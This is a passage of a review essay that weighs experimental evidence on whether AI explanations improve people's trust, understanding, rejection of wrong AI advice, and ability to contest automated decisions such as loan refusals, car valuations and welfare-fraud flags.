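Many developers hope that explanations will make people trust their systems more. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. The abstract calls this moderate, but it is weak by the paper's own scale, on which moderate correlations start at 0.3. Differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.19 squared).

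That average also combines very different results. The variation that Atf and Lewis report suggests that the true correlation in a particular setting could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.4. In an experiment in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations of a software agent's choices even led to less trust than no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex.

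Who made a system can matter more to people's trust than how well it is explained. Atf and Lewis describe a study in Vienna of a tool that calculated users' carbon footprints. Participants appreciated the detailed account of how it worked, but trusted it largely because they believed researchers had made it rather than a company seeking profit.

A correlation between people's ratings of an explanation and their trust in the system also doesn't show which one influences the other. Someone who already likes the system may rate both highly. The correlation doesn't show whether the trust is deserved either. An explanation that helped the applicant find the mistake in her file should make her trust that refusal less.

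The meta-analysis offers some evidence that adding explanations slightly raises users' trust scores, but it does not cover whether users understand the system any better.

### A conversational explanation assistant

He et al. measured felt understanding, trust and behaviour in one experiment. They asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answers. The AI was right about seven of the ten applicants.

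One group saw only the advice. Another could also use a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions and counterfactuals. Two groups got the same explanations through a scripted chat assistant, which for one of the groups also highlighted the factors participants had said were important to them. The last group could type any question to an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.

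People with the dashboard or a scripted assistant rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the advice, but their decisions weren't significantly more accurate. Average accuracy ranged from 62% with advice alone to 67% with the basic scripted assistant, so every group did worse than the AI's 70%.

The explanations also made people more likely to give up correct answers. When people had been right at first and the AI was wrong, those who saw only the advice kept their answer 57% of the time on average. That fell to 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 assistant. Among people with explanations, those who felt they had learned more about the important factors were less likely to keep a correct answer (correlation −0.29).

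According to the abstract, chat gave people a better understanding than the dashboard, but the difference between the dashboard and the scripted assistants wasn't statistically significant. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other explanation groups on the objective measure, even though it spent the most time on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 34 for the dashboard group. An assistant that answers any question fluently may make people feel well informed without teaching them what the model relies on.

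Higher scores on the objective measure went with better accuracy overall but, surprisingly, also with giving up more correct answers (a correlation of −0.30). The way the researchers measured understanding is a more likely explanation than real understanding making people rely on a system too much. They asked people which three factors had most influenced their own decision and compared the answers with the factors that counted most in the model. Someone who knew exactly what the model used but disagreed with it would get a low score, so the measure partly captures agreement. It would have been better to ask which three factors counted most for the AI.

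The link between felt understanding and overreliance is also only a correlation. People who were generally more inclined to trust technology gave higher ratings and followed the AI more often, which could explain part of the link. The differences between the groups are stronger evidence because the researchers assigned most participants to groups at random, although they added the GPT-4 group later.

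### Control without better understanding

If people don't learn much from the explanations they receive, letting them choose what to explore might help. Kölmel and colleagues tested this with 64 students of technical subjects in Karlsruhe. The students studied an invented system with five inputs, labelled A to E, and a yes-or-no output. The letters had no meaning, so the students couldn't guess the rule from what they already knew.

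The students spent 30 minutes looking at ten cases and generating as many counterfactuals as they liked. One group used fixed settings, a second used settings that the computer changed at random, and a third used sliders to control which inputs the counterfactuals would change. All three groups could learn about the same amount from the explanations, so the comparison is fairer than most.

| | Fixed settings | Random settings | Sliders |
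|---|---|---|---|
| Cases opened plus sets of counterfactuals generated | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Score on the test (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

The students answered questions about which inputs mattered, what the output would be in new cases, and which change would reverse the output. Those with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but test scores didn't differ significantly. The slider group was also more frustrated and felt that they understood less.

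Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the students with fixed settings had an illusion of understanding. But both groups did about equally well on the test, so the students with sliders might instead have underestimated what they knew. A self-rating of 4.3 out of 7 can't be compared directly with a test score of 7.7 out of 10, so the study doesn't show which group judged itself more accurately. It was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from the sliders, and the students with fixed settings already did well, which left limited room for improvement.

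Ratings can also understate how much an explanation helps. In Cau and Spano's *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (2025), 288 people decided whether to approve eight loan requests. Participants found counterfactuals less understandable than other explanations but made more accurate decisions with them overall. A developer who chose the top-rated format would have dropped counterfactuals. But the gain came mostly from following the AI when it was right, so it doesn't prove that people understood the model better.

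### When understanding did improve

Some explanations have improved people's results on objective tests. Kölmel and colleagues describe three such studies:

- Cheng and colleagues (2019) explained a system that assessed student applications. People who could change the inputs to the explanation with sliders understood the system better than people with a static version, but took longer.
- Bove and colleagues (2023) found that people understood loan decisions better when they saw several counterfactuals instead of one. They also felt that they understood more and were more satisfied.
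- Suffian and colleagues (2025) found that counterfactuals improved understanding, satisfaction and trust more when users could give feedback on them.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a small 2013 study in which Kulesza and colleagues found that 17 non-experts understood a recommendation system better when they learned about the whole process behind its results. Shymanski and his co-authors had also found in an earlier experiment that people who got useful explanations of chess puzzles did better on later tests than people who got empty ones. In VanNostrand and colleagues' loan experiment, people also did better with ranges than with single targets.

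Most of these explanations gave people extra information about how the output changed from case to case, and the tests covered the same kind of information. Several counterfactuals, for example, contain more information about a model than one does. Having this information probably matters more than interaction itself. In 2022, Bove and colleagues found no improvement in objective understanding from a display whose interactive part only sorted and presented the relevant factors, although people were more satisfied with it. When Kölmel and colleagues gave everyone similar information, control made no clear difference.

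The tasks were also suited to learning. People worked through several examples or explored one system for a while, and in the pension and chess experiments they practised before the test. Most participants were not experts, but they had agreed to take part and had time to study the explanations. In the pension experiment, they could earn money for accurate answers.

What people already know also affects how they respond to an explanation. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) gave 96 people explanations of how a system had classified handwritten digits, some the familiar 0 to 9 and others in Kannada, an Indian script. Familiarity greatly changed how long people took and how correct and helpful they found the system's answers and explanations. A lender that tests its letter on its own staff could therefore get good results that don't apply to its customers.

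The loan applicant gets one letter about one decision, with no practice and no feedback, so she is unlikely to learn how the model evaluates other applicants. She doesn't need to know that to contest the refusal, because the letter can show her the mistake in her own file.

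## Testing whether people reject wrong recommendations

People have to notice that a recommendation is wrong before they can reject it. To test whether explanations help them notice, researchers mix wrong recommendations with right ones and count how many of each people accept.

### The early experiments

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether it was right or wrong, although many developers had expected explanations to help people catch its mistakes. The same year, a team led by Zana Buçinca tested ways of making people think before they accepted advice, such as asking for their own decision first. People tested this way followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the recommendation and explanation straight away, but they liked the experience less.

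Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's recommendation against what they stand to gain. In their maze experiments, explanations that made the AI's route easy enough to check reduced overreliance. In 2024, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

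Much of this research used explanations such as highlighted words or lists of factors. A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one, so newer experiments test how such arguments affect people who can't easily check them.

### Arguments for and against an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately chose questions that participants could barely answer. They recruited high school graduates and gave each eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. A language model had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

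The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the model's answers. A second also saw an argument for each answer, which another model wrote afterwards, and a third saw arguments for and against each answer. The fourth group saw the reasoning trace, which is the text the model generates before it answers, and the fifth saw a summary of that trace.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
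|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. Reasoning traces widened it as much as two-sided arguments did. People who saw the traces accepted many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that only two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

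They also write that traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was 47% among people who saw only the answers and 41% to 44% in every other group, so false trust was lower with every kind of explanation.

Two-sided arguments produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54% to 47% is a difference of about seven judgements. The true effect could plausibly range from a drop of about 21 points to a rise of about 7. The rise from 54% to 58% with one-sided arguments is even less certain. These results justify a larger experiment, but they aren't enough to show that two-sided arguments work.

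Arguments against an answer might also make people doubt an answer they already know. Among participants who said they knew the solution immediately, those who saw only the answer judged 80% of answers correctly, compared with 62% for those who saw both sides. Among participants who said they couldn't solve the problem, those who saw both sides did better, judging 57% correctly compared with 47% for those who saw only the answer. These subgroups are even smaller, so the pattern may not replicate.

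Another experiment, by Kim and colleagues in 2025, used general knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Inconsistencies probably help because a reader can see that two sentences contradict each other without knowing which is true. But a wrong answer can also come with a consistent explanation.

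### Wrong advice about car prices

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, is closer to the car buyer's task. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. For 102 of them, the AI's answer came with a feature attribution showing how much each fact about the car had counted. The real model was right about 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until it was right only half the time.

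On average, participants gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice 1.0 times in 12 and corrected a wrong answer by following right advice 0.6 times, so the advice left them with slightly fewer right answers than if they had ignored it. The explanations made little difference. Receiving an explanation had a correlation of 0.105 with following wrong advice and 0.039 with following right advice, and with 200 people neither figure is clearly different from zero.

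Matschak and colleagues argue that this overall effect is small because two larger effects partly offset each other. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. In the statistical model, higher transparency ratings were associated with following less wrong advice (−0.255) when beliefs about the AI's competence and responsibility were held constant. However, people who found the AI transparent also tended to think it competent and to hold it responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with following more wrong advice (+0.211 and +0.217). The three figures add up to +0.173, so on balance people who found the AI more transparent followed more wrong advice.

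The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they couldn't assign people's beliefs. They asked about those beliefs after the 12 cars, so someone who had followed the AI several times might have rated it as competent to justify having done so. The links plausibly explain how explanations cause overreliance, but they don't prove it.

The dashboard of explanations in He and colleagues' loan experiment did much clearer harm. It showed people more than a single list of factors, and the AI in that experiment was right more often, so people had more information to persuade them and more reason to trust the system. Neither experiment gives the car buyer much reason to expect that a list of factors will reveal a bad valuation, and the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues doesn't either.

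### Why reasons can make wrong advice more convincing

People often take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right in 56% of their judgements. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and were right in 67%. They seem to have judged the answer partly by how good the text looked. This worked fairly well when a wrong answer came with a confused trace, but it didn't help them reject a wrong answer that came with a clear one.

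Participants rated the one-sided arguments as helpful most often, in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the traces. But a different model wrote those arguments after the first model had given its answer, so they couldn't show how the first model had reached it.

Responsibility may matter as much as competence. Someone who thinks the AI will be blamed for a mistake has less reason to look for one. The clerk might sign a refusal more readily if his screen lists three reasons for it, because he could point to them if anyone complained. Matschak and colleagues found links of about the same size for responsibility and trust, but the same doubt about cause and effect applies to both.

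Checking also takes effort, so it can be sensible to skip it. Suppose the car buyer thinks there is a 15% chance that the AI is wrong to call the price fair, in which case he would overpay by 1,000 euros. A check certain to catch the error would be worth 0.15 × 1,000 = 150 euros to him. He wouldn't pay a mechanic 200 euros for it, but he might spend an hour comparing advertisements.

An explanation can change this calculation in two ways. It might persuade him that the chance of error is only 5%, which would lower the value of the check to 50 euros, and he might skip the hour-long check as well. Skipping it is fine if the chance really is 5%, but not if the reasons merely sound good. Or the explanation might include links to six similar cars, so that the check takes five minutes and he would probably do it even if the chance of error were 5%.

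The most useful test of an explanation is whether it makes the answer easier to check than to work out. It easily can for a maze, because tracing a drawn route is faster than finding one. But a reader who can't solve a physics exam problem will also struggle to find the faulty step in a solution. Fok and Weld argue in a 2024 paper that explanations rarely make AI advice easier to check in this way, and that people and AI systems therefore seldom do better together than the better of the two would alone.

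The clerk can verify "two missed payments, from a file dated August 2025" by ordering a new file, but he can't verify the 0.23 from the shares of each factor without recalculating the model's output.

### Learning to decide without the AI

An explanation might also help people judge later cases without advice. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025) with 628 American adults, who chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for invented people. Participants did five cases alone, then 14 with an AI that was right about ten of them, then five more alone. A comparison group never had the AI.

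Some participants got an ordinary explanation, which gave the reasons for the AI's choice. Others got a contrastive explanation, which compared the AI's choice with the one most people would probably make. The researchers predicted the popular choice with a separate model trained on laypeople's answers. One of the invented people, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Her contrastive explanation was that resistance training, the popular choice, might build muscle better, but pilates was preferable because of her flexibility goal.

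In the last five cases, people who had seen contrastive explanations chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had never had the AI. These figures are adjusted for how well people did at the start. The eight-point advantage over ordinary explanations is the best evidence here that the content of an explanation can improve people's own judgement. It is a short-term result, since the last cases came immediately after the others and were of the same kind.

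How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned. Contrastive explanations also benefited some participants more than others. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about considering other viewpoints got 52% right after these explanations, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

Contrastive explanations did not help people reject wrong advice while they were receiving it. When the AI was wrong, people chose its suggestion 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Across all the groups with an AI, people got 14% of these cases right, compared with 29% for people without an AI.

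The experiment's design partly explains this. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the wrong exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose, and the contrastive explanation compared it with another wrong exercise, so the right one never appeared in the explanation. The 58% also includes people who would have made the same mistake without the AI. But real systems also make mistakes that people commonly make, so the risk isn't limited to the experiment. A contrast with what people usually think can teach the car buyer something about cars, but it won't protect him from a misconception he shares with the system.

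### Overriding a lending model

In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, with an AI's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to override the AI's recommendation when explanations revealed that it penalised borrowers for being non-White or female.

This is a clear example of an explanation leading people to reject advice, but the advice was wrong in a different sense from a mistaken car valuation. Chan describes the overridden recommendations as the ones that maximised profit. If he had scored decisions only by profit, as most experiments score them by accuracy, the overrides would have counted as mistakes. Researchers testing whether people reject wrong advice therefore have to define "wrong" in advance, and for lending the definition should include unlawful discrimination.

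The explanations only work if people look at them. Participants sought out the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations when their bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid. They avoided the explanations less when these appeared to be purely financial, or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. People who just wanted to read less would have avoided the financial explanations too, so participants seem to have preferred not to know that a profitable recommendation was discriminatory, which Chan calls willful ignorance.

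Participants in a second experiment undervalued explanations even when the explanations added to their private information and made their decisions more accurate. They didn't think through how useful an explanation would be when combined with what they already knew. Both results are reasons not to hide explanations behind a button. A lender that wants its clerks to catch bad recommendations should show them the reasons by default, and shouldn't pay them based only on how many borrowers repay.

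### How often do people question a chatbot?

Participants in an experiment know that their task is to judge the AI's answers, but people using a chatbot at home have other things to do, and nobody asks them whether they accept each answer. Biswas and Lin (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026) studied what these people type after the chatbot answers, using two large collections of conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release.

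The researchers found 368,644 replies to answers that a user could in principle have checked. In 28.7% of these replies, the user questioned the answer. Some users asked for support, as in "What is your source?", and the researchers call this checking. Others disputed the answer or offered a correction, which they call challenging. In the other 71.3% of replies, the user carried on without visible doubt.

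The 28.7% isn't the share of chatbot answers that people verify, because it leaves out everyone who read an answer and closed the window. It also counts users who looked the answer up elsewhere as accepting it if their next message showed no doubt. A language model assigned the labels, and one human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checking and challenging labels in a sample. The reviewer didn't measure how many doubtful replies the model missed. The conversations also don't show whether the answers were wrong, so a user who disputes a correct answer counts the same as one who catches an error.

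How often users questioned the chatbot varied widely. Among conversations with at least five such replies, users in the top tenth questioned the chatbot in at least 71% of replies. Of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 14% were in this top tenth, compared with 5% of those about writing. Some of this difference might arise because wrong code often makes a program fail, so the user learns of the mistake without having to look for it.

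The answers also gave users little to check. About 32% invoked research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.3% included a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because about a third of the matches in a small sample were false. The second could be too low if the saved records lack some links that users saw. After allowing for the false matches, answers that invoked an authority still outnumbered those with a web address by about 16 to 1.

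Users questioned a chatbot's answer more often when it suggested verifying something. Relative to accepting the answer, they were about 1.23 times as likely to check it and 1.24 times as likely to challenge it. For answers that expressed uncertainty, the figures were lower, at 1.10 and 1.04. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic and several other differences, but a chatbot may suggest verification mainly when its answer is doubtful, and users might have questioned those answers anyway.

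### Sources

Sources are probably the most useful thing a designer can add to make an answer easier to check. Kim and colleagues found in an experiment that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. But Biswas and Lin cite research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

A source should therefore lead directly to the fact the reader needs. "According to market data" is useless to the car buyer, and a link to a website's front page is little better. Links to six advertisements for similar cars let him compare the prices himself. This takes him a few minutes, and the developer has to make sure that the linked pages support the answer.

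### Arguments on both sides

Arguments against an answer can make people reject right answers as well as wrong ones. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw both sides accepted about 11 fewer of every 100 wrong answers than people who saw only the argument in favour, but also about 6 fewer of every 100 right ones. If people keep accepting answers at the same rates, showing both sides leads to more correct judgements only if the AI is right less than about two-thirds of the time. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, showing both sides reduces total harm as long as the AI is right less than about 95% of the time.

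People may also get used to counter-arguments. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested showing them only when people trusted the AI a great deal. Groups of 30 laypeople answered school science questions, and groups of 20 doctors diagnosed invented patients. Each person did 30 cases. For each case, they decided alone, saw the AI's advice and its stated confidence, made a final decision, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

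Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. When they initially disagreed with a wrong diagnosis from the AI, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

In some groups, the AI's advice came with one or two reasons why it might be wrong whenever a person's trust was above 8. At those moments, overreliance was 10% to 23% lower than in groups that never saw counter-arguments, and final decisions were 8% to 20% more accurate. Showing the counter-arguments every time helped less. In the version where the AI overstated its confidence, people with high trust who always saw counter-arguments did worse than people who never saw them.

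This approach requires measuring how much the user trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants after every case, which would soon annoy chatbot users, and they couldn't estimate trust accurately enough from behaviour alone. Their participants also learned the right answer each time, whereas the car buyer may never find out what the car was worth. A developer could instead show counter-arguments only for expensive or dangerous decisions, but this experiment didn't test that.

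Showing supporting arguments only when people's trust was low also helped, reducing rejections of correct recommendations by 13% to 31%. Such arguments can therefore reduce excessive doubt in one person but add to overconfidence in another.

### Deciding first

People who decide before seeing the advice have their own answer to compare with it. Asking people to decide first reduced overreliance in the 2021 experiment, but Buçinca and colleagues found no such benefit in 2025. People who chose an exercise first and then saw a contrastive explanation followed wrong advice 59% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw everything at once. Those who chose first also felt less competent and less free in their decisions.

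One possible reason is that the AI's wrong suggestions in the 2025 experiment were popular choices. If somebody has already chosen the same wrong exercise as the AI, deciding first can only make them more confident. Deciding first is more promising where the person has information that the system lacks, because they are then less likely to make the same mistakes.

A short wait may be an easier way to slow people down. Srinivasan and Thomason made people with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before giving a final answer, and this reduced overreliance on the science questions. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown before the advice when trust was low, didn't help.

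### The car buyer and the clerk

The car buyer can write down what he would pay before he asks the AI system. The system's answer could then combine sources with a specific reason for doubt:

> The price of 8,900 euros looks fair. Six similar cars, linked below, cost between 8,400 and 9,600 euros. The price would be too high if the timing belt is due for replacement, which can cost several hundred euros. The advertisement does not mention the belt, so I suggest asking the seller for the invoice before you agree on a price.

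The doubt in this answer is one that he can settle by asking for a document.

To decide first, the clerk would have to open each file and record whether he would lend before seeing the model's estimate, 0.23 in this case. Doing this for every application would take too long, and his judgement may well be worse than the model's. The lender could require it only for estimates close to the limit, say from 0.17 to 0.23. It could also show the date of the credit file on the screen beside the missed payments, with a button for ordering a new copy. The clerk could then discover with one click that the bank had corrected the entry.

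## Whether people given explanations contest decisions and win

If the clerk signs the refusal without ordering a new credit file, the bank's mistake will stand unless the applicant disputes it. She has to notice the wrong entry, decide it is worth disputing, file an objection, get someone to consider her evidence, and win. An explanation could help at any of these steps, but most research stops before anyone files an objection.

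### From noticing to winning

In an invented example, 1,000 applicants are each refused a loan because of an error in their file. 200 of them notice the error with the passable letter, which names the factors but gives no figures, and 600 notice it with the new letter. The remaining rates are the same for both letters: half of those who notice think a dispute is worthwhile, 40% of those file one, 90% of those who file get a proper hearing, and 75% of those heard win. This gives 27 successful disputes with the passable letter and 81 with the new one.

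| Applicants who | Passable letter | New letter |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | 200 | 600 |
| Think it worth disputing | 100 | 300 |
| File an objection | 40 | 120 |
| Get someone to consider the evidence | 36 | 108 |
| Win | 27 | 81 |

The new letter triples the number of people who win to 81 out of 1,000, but the other 919 still don't get the loan they should have had. If the lender also made objecting easy enough that 80% of those who thought it worthwhile did it, the number of winners would double to 162.

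Objections succeed 67.5% of the time with either letter (27 of 40 and 81 of 120). A lender that tracked only this success rate would conclude the new letter made no difference.

No experiment appears to have randomly assigned different explanations to people facing real decisions and then counted who appeals and who wins. Counting appeals alone would not be enough, because a good explanation can also show people that they have no case. As an American participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said, "you might realize that there is no reason for you to appeal". The best measure is therefore the share of wrong decisions that people get reversed.

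### Appeals and perceived fairness

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, varied explanations and the right to appeal in the same experiment. They told 267 people about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had used an algorithm to refuse a loan for a house or a holiday. Some participants learned how much each piece of information had affected the decision and which changes would have led to approval, while others saw only what information the bank had asked for.

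The researchers also varied what Kim could do about the refusal. In one version, Kim couldn't appeal. In another, Kim could object, send more information and have the same system reassess the application. In a third, Kim could ask a human who hadn't been involved to make a new decision.

Explanations made the information Kim received seem fairer, and a right to appeal made the process seem fairer. The right to appeal improved people's view of the process about as much without an explanation as with one, and the data were about 13 times more likely if an explanation didn't change this effect than if it did. Having a bank employee check the cases in which the algorithm was unsure made no clear difference to how fair the process seemed.

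Participants didn't think Kim had much of a say, even with an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to express a view at −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 with an objection to the same system and −0.65 with a new human decision. They also rated Kim's influence on the outcome below zero in all three versions.

The experiment doesn't measure any of the five steps. Participants judged somebody else's refusal, had none of Kim's records to check, and had nothing to file. Perceived fairness is also a doubtful substitute for measuring appeals, because someone who finds the process fair may be more willing to accept a wrong refusal. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also uses perceived fairness as its outcome, comparing different arrangements of decision-makers.

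Before the loan experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 other people which kinds of explanation would best help a refused applicant contest the decision. A combination of factor weights and counterfactuals got 29% of the choices, compared with 17% for counterfactuals alone. When asked what they would contest, 28 of the 58 mentioned the factors or their weights and 10 mentioned the use of AI itself, which are complaints about how the lender decides rather than about errors in the application.

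*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that most studies treat explanations as ends in themselves, and that researchers should judge explanations in relation to the right to contest. Yurrita wants explanations to include why an institution built and deployed the system. This would help people who object to the rule, but the loan applicant, who objects to one line of her file, needs it much less.

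### What people flagged for fraud would dispute

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. The interviews were about a system that Amsterdam had designed to estimate which reported homes were illegal holiday rentals, so that city staff could decide which reports to investigate. The city had not put the system into use by January 2024.

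Each participant read a fictional letter from their own city warning that they had rented out their home illegally. It mentioned a penalty of up to 21,750 euros and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then got an information sheet about the system, including a feature attribution for their case (street code +3.87, anonymous report +2.5, floor area +0.63 and so on).

Every participant wanted most to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of factors didn't tell them. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. They distinguished the factors that had raised the system's estimate from the rule they had supposedly broken, and they needed to know the rule to decide whether they had a case.

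An owner who had rented out the home with a licence could send the licence. An owner who had never rented it out would have to prove that she hadn't, and some participants began to question the system itself only in that situation. "Street code +3.87" gives such an owner nothing to disprove, since she does live on that street. If the city told her that a neighbour had seen tourists arrive on 4 July, she might be able to show that her sister was staying with her that week.

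Technical knowledge affected what information participants thought they could use. Those who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they didn't see how knowing this would help their objection. Some with more knowledge wanted to ask about the data, privacy and bias. Only people with experience with AI fairness generally expected to use details of the model, such as the weights it gave each factor.

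Participants also agreed that correcting the system's mistakes wasn't their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One thought the city's employees should challenge the system's result before sending the letter.

These interviews cover the first two steps and people's plans for the third. The participants rented out their homes, so they had a plausible personal stake, but nobody had threatened them with a penalty. In a real case, some might give up sooner and others might fight harder.

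Several participants thought they could challenge the system itself only as a group. A group challenge has succeeded at least once. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a court case about EVAAS, a statistical model that scored teachers in Houston on their pupils' test results. In 2017, a federal judge let the teachers' claim proceed because they had no meaningful way to check their scores, and the school district later settled. The teachers succeeded partly because they lacked an explanation, so a successful challenge doesn't always show that an explanation helped.

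### Can people without technical training use the information?

Timothée Schmude, a researcher at the University of Vienna, studies how explanations can help AI novices, his term for people with no technical background in AI. Most of his work concerns an Austrian system that used facts such as age, education and work history to estimate job-seekers' chances of finding work. Counsellors at the public employment agency would have used the estimates to decide what support to offer. The agency put the project on hold in 2021, before the system went into regular use.

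*Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI* (Schmude, 2025) summarises two early interview studies. In the first, 30 people in Vienna saw slides about the system and got further information in writing, in conversation or through interactive controls. People liked being able to talk the explanation through, while those who got written comments tended to forget information or have trouble applying it.

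In the second, 24 people had half an hour to ask anything they liked about a system before a simulated public vote on whether to adopt it. Half asked about the job-seeker system and half about a health wristband. Many asked why an institution wanted the system and how it would affect relations between people, which standard explanation methods don't cover. People who saw the system as risky asked mostly about its purpose and consequences.

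In a third study, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, tested whether people could use such information. They gave 43 novices a set of 36 printed cards, each with a question and a short answer about the data, the model, its use or its political context. Twelve people worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups. Participants read about Harald, an invented job-seeker, and answered four questions about him:

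1. Can he change the data stored about him, for example to correct it?
2. Is his estimated chance of employment high, medium or low?
3. Which support will he get?
4. Can he appeal against the decision?

The first and last questions are closest to what a person affected by a decision needs to know before filing a challenge. People working alone averaged about 3.2 correct answers out of four, compared with 2.2 for people in groups. Someone guessing at random would average 1.7.

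This doesn't show that people understand explanations better alone. Those working alone had 20 minutes for the questions, while the groups had 15. Almost all of them also had university degrees, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two settings at random.

The two groups of people who were or had been looking for work, whom the system would have affected, averaged only 1.5 correct answers, no better than guessing. One compared the cards to letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." Another said she was too stupid for the task. There were only eight people in these groups, so the average is rough, but it is a reason not to test explanations only on confident, educated readers.

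The first question asked whether Harald could have a wrong entry corrected. In one group, a job trainer went through his details and suggested that he could get married, have children or change his career. Those steps would change his data, but they are recourse, not correction. Some readers may make the same mistake if a letter says only that "you can update your information".

The groups did better at finding objections to the system as a whole. One group noticed that it would give an IT graduate a 30% chance of employment and a cleaner with only compulsory schooling a 52% chance. In another group, a social counsellor supported the system until she saw that it favoured men and counted caring duties against women only. Three of that group's four members supported the system at first, and all three changed their minds. Harald could not have found this objection in an explanation of his own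 score, because he is a man.

But participants also learned from the cards that job-seekers had no way to contest the system's decisions. In the exercise, the groups could vote against introducing the system, and seven of the eight did, but Harald could not use what they had found. The study therefore tests only whether people can find grounds for a challenge.

### Advisers

People who help claimants may make better use of an explanation than the claimants themselves. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (2026), Schmude, Pahr and colleagues worked with social counsellors to design a tool for understanding and contesting the results of a system that detects welfare fraud. They first studied what information the counsellors needed, then turned those needs into requirements, and finally designed and evaluated rough and more finished versions of the tool.

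The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and ways to explore the model's predictions. They wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and considerate of how a client might feel reading about an accusation of fraud. The explanations revealed possible grounds for a challenge and made it easier to talk to clients. A conversational version let counsellors ask about whatever a case required, but human involvement in the challenge remained crucial.

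These findings concern the tool and how counsellors would use it, not how many clients won, so they are evidence only about preparing a challenge. But there are good reasons to expect advisers to help at the later steps too. A counsellor who handles 50 similar refusals a year learns which objections succeed and may notice that a system keeps making the same mistake, neither of which a client can learn from a single letter. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of American public defenders faced with AI evidence in court, cites research in which public bodies found it hard to make their systems contestable, partly because ordinary citizens struggle with measures of a model's performance. An adviser can learn once what those measures mean and use that knowledge for every client.

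Expertise in the subject isn't enough, though. In the study with the cards, the four groups of counsellors, trainers and similar staff averaged 2.6 correct answers out of four. One group got all four right, and another averaged 1.3.

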